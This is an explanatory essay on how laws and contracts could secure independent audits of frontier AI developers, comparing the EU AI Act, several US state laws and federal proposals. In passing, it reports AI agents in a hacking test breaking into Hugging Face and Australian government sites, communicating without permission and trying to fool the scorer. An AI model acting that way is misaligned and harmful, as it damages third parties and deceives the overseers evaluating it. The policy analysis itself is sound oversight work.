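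Personal connections can also create conflicts of interest. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among critics who question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP. That addresses direct funding but not friendships, past jobs or other donors. Publishing each evaluator's relevant connections would let readers judge how serious the conflicts are.

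METR depends more heavily on access. Rumman Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators with privileged access "know that it comes at a cost", even if nobody tells them so. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, so the six at Anthropic made up more than 12% of them. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would lose the main source of evidence for a substantial part of its work. METR could publish a critical report without permission, but it might still have to worry about getting access for the next one.

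Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't tell them to leave after a critical finding. Reuters' account of the agreement mentions no minimum term or restriction on ending it.

A better contract would guarantee access for a fixed period and require either side to give notice before ending it early. The developer would have to publish its reasons for ending access early, and the evaluator could publish whatever it had already found. Anthropic could still decline to renew METR's access, but it couldn't quietly stop an investigation when the evidence became embarrassing.

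## Laws that require audits or compel evidence

No law requires Anthropic to give METR access, so Anthropic can decline to renew it. Legislators could require developers to hire an auditor, or they could let a public body demand evidence directly. New York City requires audits of hiring software, but employers choose the auditor. The National Transportation Safety Board can compel Boeing to hand over records. Newer AI laws combine the two approaches.

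### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to check whether they comply.

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough, or to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It can demand access to the model and its source code, and it can appoint independent experts to run the tests. The Commission therefore chooses who tests the model and what they test. Under Article 93, it can tell a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market.

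The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules, gives misleading information or refuses access. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

Articles 91 and 92 let the Commission request information and evaluate models, but they don't let it compel staff to give interviews. The Act applies to models that a company puts on the EU market. OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the company could dispute whether the Commission may examine that model.

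Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The Code allows two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment.
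- The developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and couldn't find one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The developer makes the safety comparison for the first exception, subject to conditions in the Code. The result could depend on which test the developer chooses. For example, OpenAI's and AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra gave opposite results.

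### Three state laws, one compulsory audit

California, New York and Illinois regulate "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Ten thousand chips, each doing a quadrillion calculations a second, would need nearly four months to do that many. The laws place the heaviest duties on developers of these models that have annual revenue above $500 million.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

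New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But neither state requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Under Illinois's SB 315, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor and developer can have no financial interest in each other apart from the fee, which can't depend on the result. A firm like Accenture, which earns money from services built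 on Claude, might fail this test as Anthropic's auditor if a court read "financial interest" broadly.

The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This requirement is stronger than a voluntary agreement because refusing would break the law. But only the attorney general can seek penalties, so an auditor who didn't get a document would have to rely on the state to act.

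The public will see much less than the auditor. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that developers must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit. They must also keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An investigator could therefore consult them after an accident.

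The developer also has a lot of influence over the scope of the audit. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements for its safety framework, which the developer writes. If OpenAI's framework had promised that staff would stop any test in which agents were found communicating without permission, an auditor could have reported the decision on 27 June to let such a test continue. If the framework had promised only that staff would "consider appropriate action", the same decision might have complied.

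The developer also selects and pays the auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. The ban on paying for a good result helps, but an auditor may still want to be rehired the next year.

### California's register of auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws to increase the supply of auditors. SB 813 creates a system for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess the safety of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the state must publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027.

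Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. The laws could still help a company or customer that wants an audit find a competent auditor, and a later law could require developers to use one.

### Why OpenAI didn't have to report the attack

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
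- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

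Goyal and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger the reporting duty, because the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Hundreds of agents had broken into another company, but the loss of control over them did not have to be reported because it caused no injury.

The rule on deception comes closest to covering the attack, because the agents tried to fool the scorer. OpenAI could respond that the attempt happened during an evaluation. A regulator might reply that ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, but would still have to show that the catastrophic risk was materially higher. The developer also first decides whether an incident is reportable, much as employers in New York decide whether their software needs an audit. If it decides not to report an incident, the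 state may never learn that there was doubt about whether it should have been reported.

Even reported incidents may not become public. California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts the reports from the state's public records law.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the US government order the shutdown of dangerous systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". It might not have covered the attack either, because the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

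### What California's experts recommended

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules and advise whether to require reports of incidents like the Hugging Face attack. The Government Operations Agency published its response on 16 November, after consulting four outside experts and the state's emergency office.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced proposals for the state to set baseline safety standards and for independent organisations to test models throughout training, development and use. The state would also be able to limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, and to order a company to shut down a model in an emergency.

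CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists proposals under which California would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence. The state would also consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers choose them. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, and whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

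Verifiers would also send their unredacted findings to regulators, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A developer could then remove a sensitive passage from the public report without hiding it from the state. This would have mattered for METR's Frontier Risk Report, because companies removed details that supported its main claims and readers had no regulator to check the removed details.

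If the legislature passes the proposal, an emergency shutdown would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court. The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that dealt with the threat and investigate afterwards.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require two different examinations, depending on the developer's size over the previous three years.

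| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Examination | Annual audit of compliance with its own framework | The same audit, plus continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |
| Main question | Did the company follow its framework? | Are its safeguards good enough? |

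The second question in the table is much more demanding, because a company can follow a weak framework perfectly. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could then restrict or suspend the model. Penalties would be up to $1 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order.

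The developer would still choose its auditor and verifier, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. This resembles the backchecks in Gujarat, because a verifier could lose future work over a lenient report. The threat would be less of a deterrent if nobody rechecked the models until something went wrong. A cautious verifier might also protect itself by recommending a fix for every imaginable fault, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

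The bill would also require reports of any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if no one is killed or injured. The Hugging Face attack would probably qualify, although the bill doesn't define the term.

As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting, which would affect the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November, Trahan released a revised outline that would keep stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not published the new text by the end of November.

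*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The bill was still in committee and will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but a Republican president can still veto what they pass.

### Investigators who already have powers

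Some public bodies can demand evidence from AI companies without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can order companies to answer detailed questions even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they tested and monitored chatbots for harm to children.

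Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. The FTC enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can compare what a company tells customers about safety with what its internal records show. But a dangerous model isn't necessarily an unfair or deceptive product, and the FTC has no general mandate to judge whether a model is safe enough.

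California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. OpenAI can contest that claim. If the case reaches discovery, the state could ask why OpenAI let the test continue on 27 June, a question METR and Redwood were not allowed to investigate.

OpenAI's agents also broke into Australian government websites, and an Australian parliamentary hearing examined OpenAI's access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Parliamentary committees there can have the power to summon witnesses and demand documents, but they can do little to enforce a summons against someone overseas. This is a serious limitation when most of the evidence is in California.

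Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise to test frontier models but can't compel developers to provide them, so Anthropic could decline to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of legal powers to access models among the main gaps in British regulation.

### The laws side by side

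| Law or proposal | Who picks the auditor? | Who sets the scope? | What can it compel? | What becomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission evaluation | The Commission | The Commission | Documents, information, model access and source code | The Commission must protect confidential information |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The developer, within the Code | Nothing by itself, because it is voluntary | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk |
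| California SB 53 | No audit required | The developer's framework | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Frameworks and transparency reports |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | The developer's framework | Incident reports | Frameworks and transparency reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The law and the developer's framework | Materials the auditor reasonably needs | A high-level summary of the audit |
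| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Whoever wants an audit | The client and auditor | No audit of any developer | A register of auditors |
| California's November proposals | Possibly the state | State standards | Model access, unredacted findings and emergency shutdown | Depends on the legislation |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The developer, from licensed firms for continuous assessment | Federal minimum rules and the developer's framework | Unredacted records, incident reports and emergency restrictions | A redacted audit report |

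### Cost, standards, secrecy and staff

Technology companies object to the cost of complying with many different laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that replacing state AI laws with a single federal standard would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate is of little use for judging what audits cost.

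The audits themselves would be cheap for the companies these laws cover. A developer that barely met the FRONTIER Act's threshold for large companies would be spending about $333 million a year on AI, so a $1 million audit would add 0.3%. Staff time and delayed launches could cost more. If several states required audits, they could reduce the burden by accepting the same report.

A more serious objection is that there is no agreed way to audit a frontier model. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist for AI safety. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Suppose a model brings $10 billion in benefits and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. It would pass if the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, an expected loss of $100 million, but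 fail if the chance were 1 in 50, an expected loss of $20 billion. No current test can reliably distinguish between these two probabilities.

Some auditors in New York City tested hiring software on random scores, perhaps because the law required audits before good standards existed. But auditors can answer simpler questions without fully developed methods, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised or ignored an alert. Legislators could require those checks now and add harder judgements as methods improve.

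Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that compulsory audits can also encourage companies to do the minimum, which can make deeper changes harder to achieve. Voluntary work such as METR's at Anthropic may therefore be useful alongside a legal minimum, because a company that invites an evaluator may be more willing to act on the findings.

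Developers worry that auditors and regulators will leak their secrets. The laws mostly deal with this by letting auditors see unredacted material while the public gets a summary. Goyal and colleagues propose another compromise, in which a developer that won't reveal a model's internals gives the auditor more data or computing power instead. Their results suggest that this would work better for audits of unequal treatment than for checks for manipulated answers.

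Governments also need people who can understand the evidence they demand. New York City's regulator struggled to check compliance with the hiring law, and AI laboratories are much harder to examine than job advertisements. The FRONTIER Act would give a new federal office 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers, including rules for judging their methods and independence.

The EU's approach of appointing outside experts would help, but there are few of them, and they may already work with the companies a regulator wants to investigate. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, which could bring more people into the field. Even a small public office could run backchecks like those in Gujarat.
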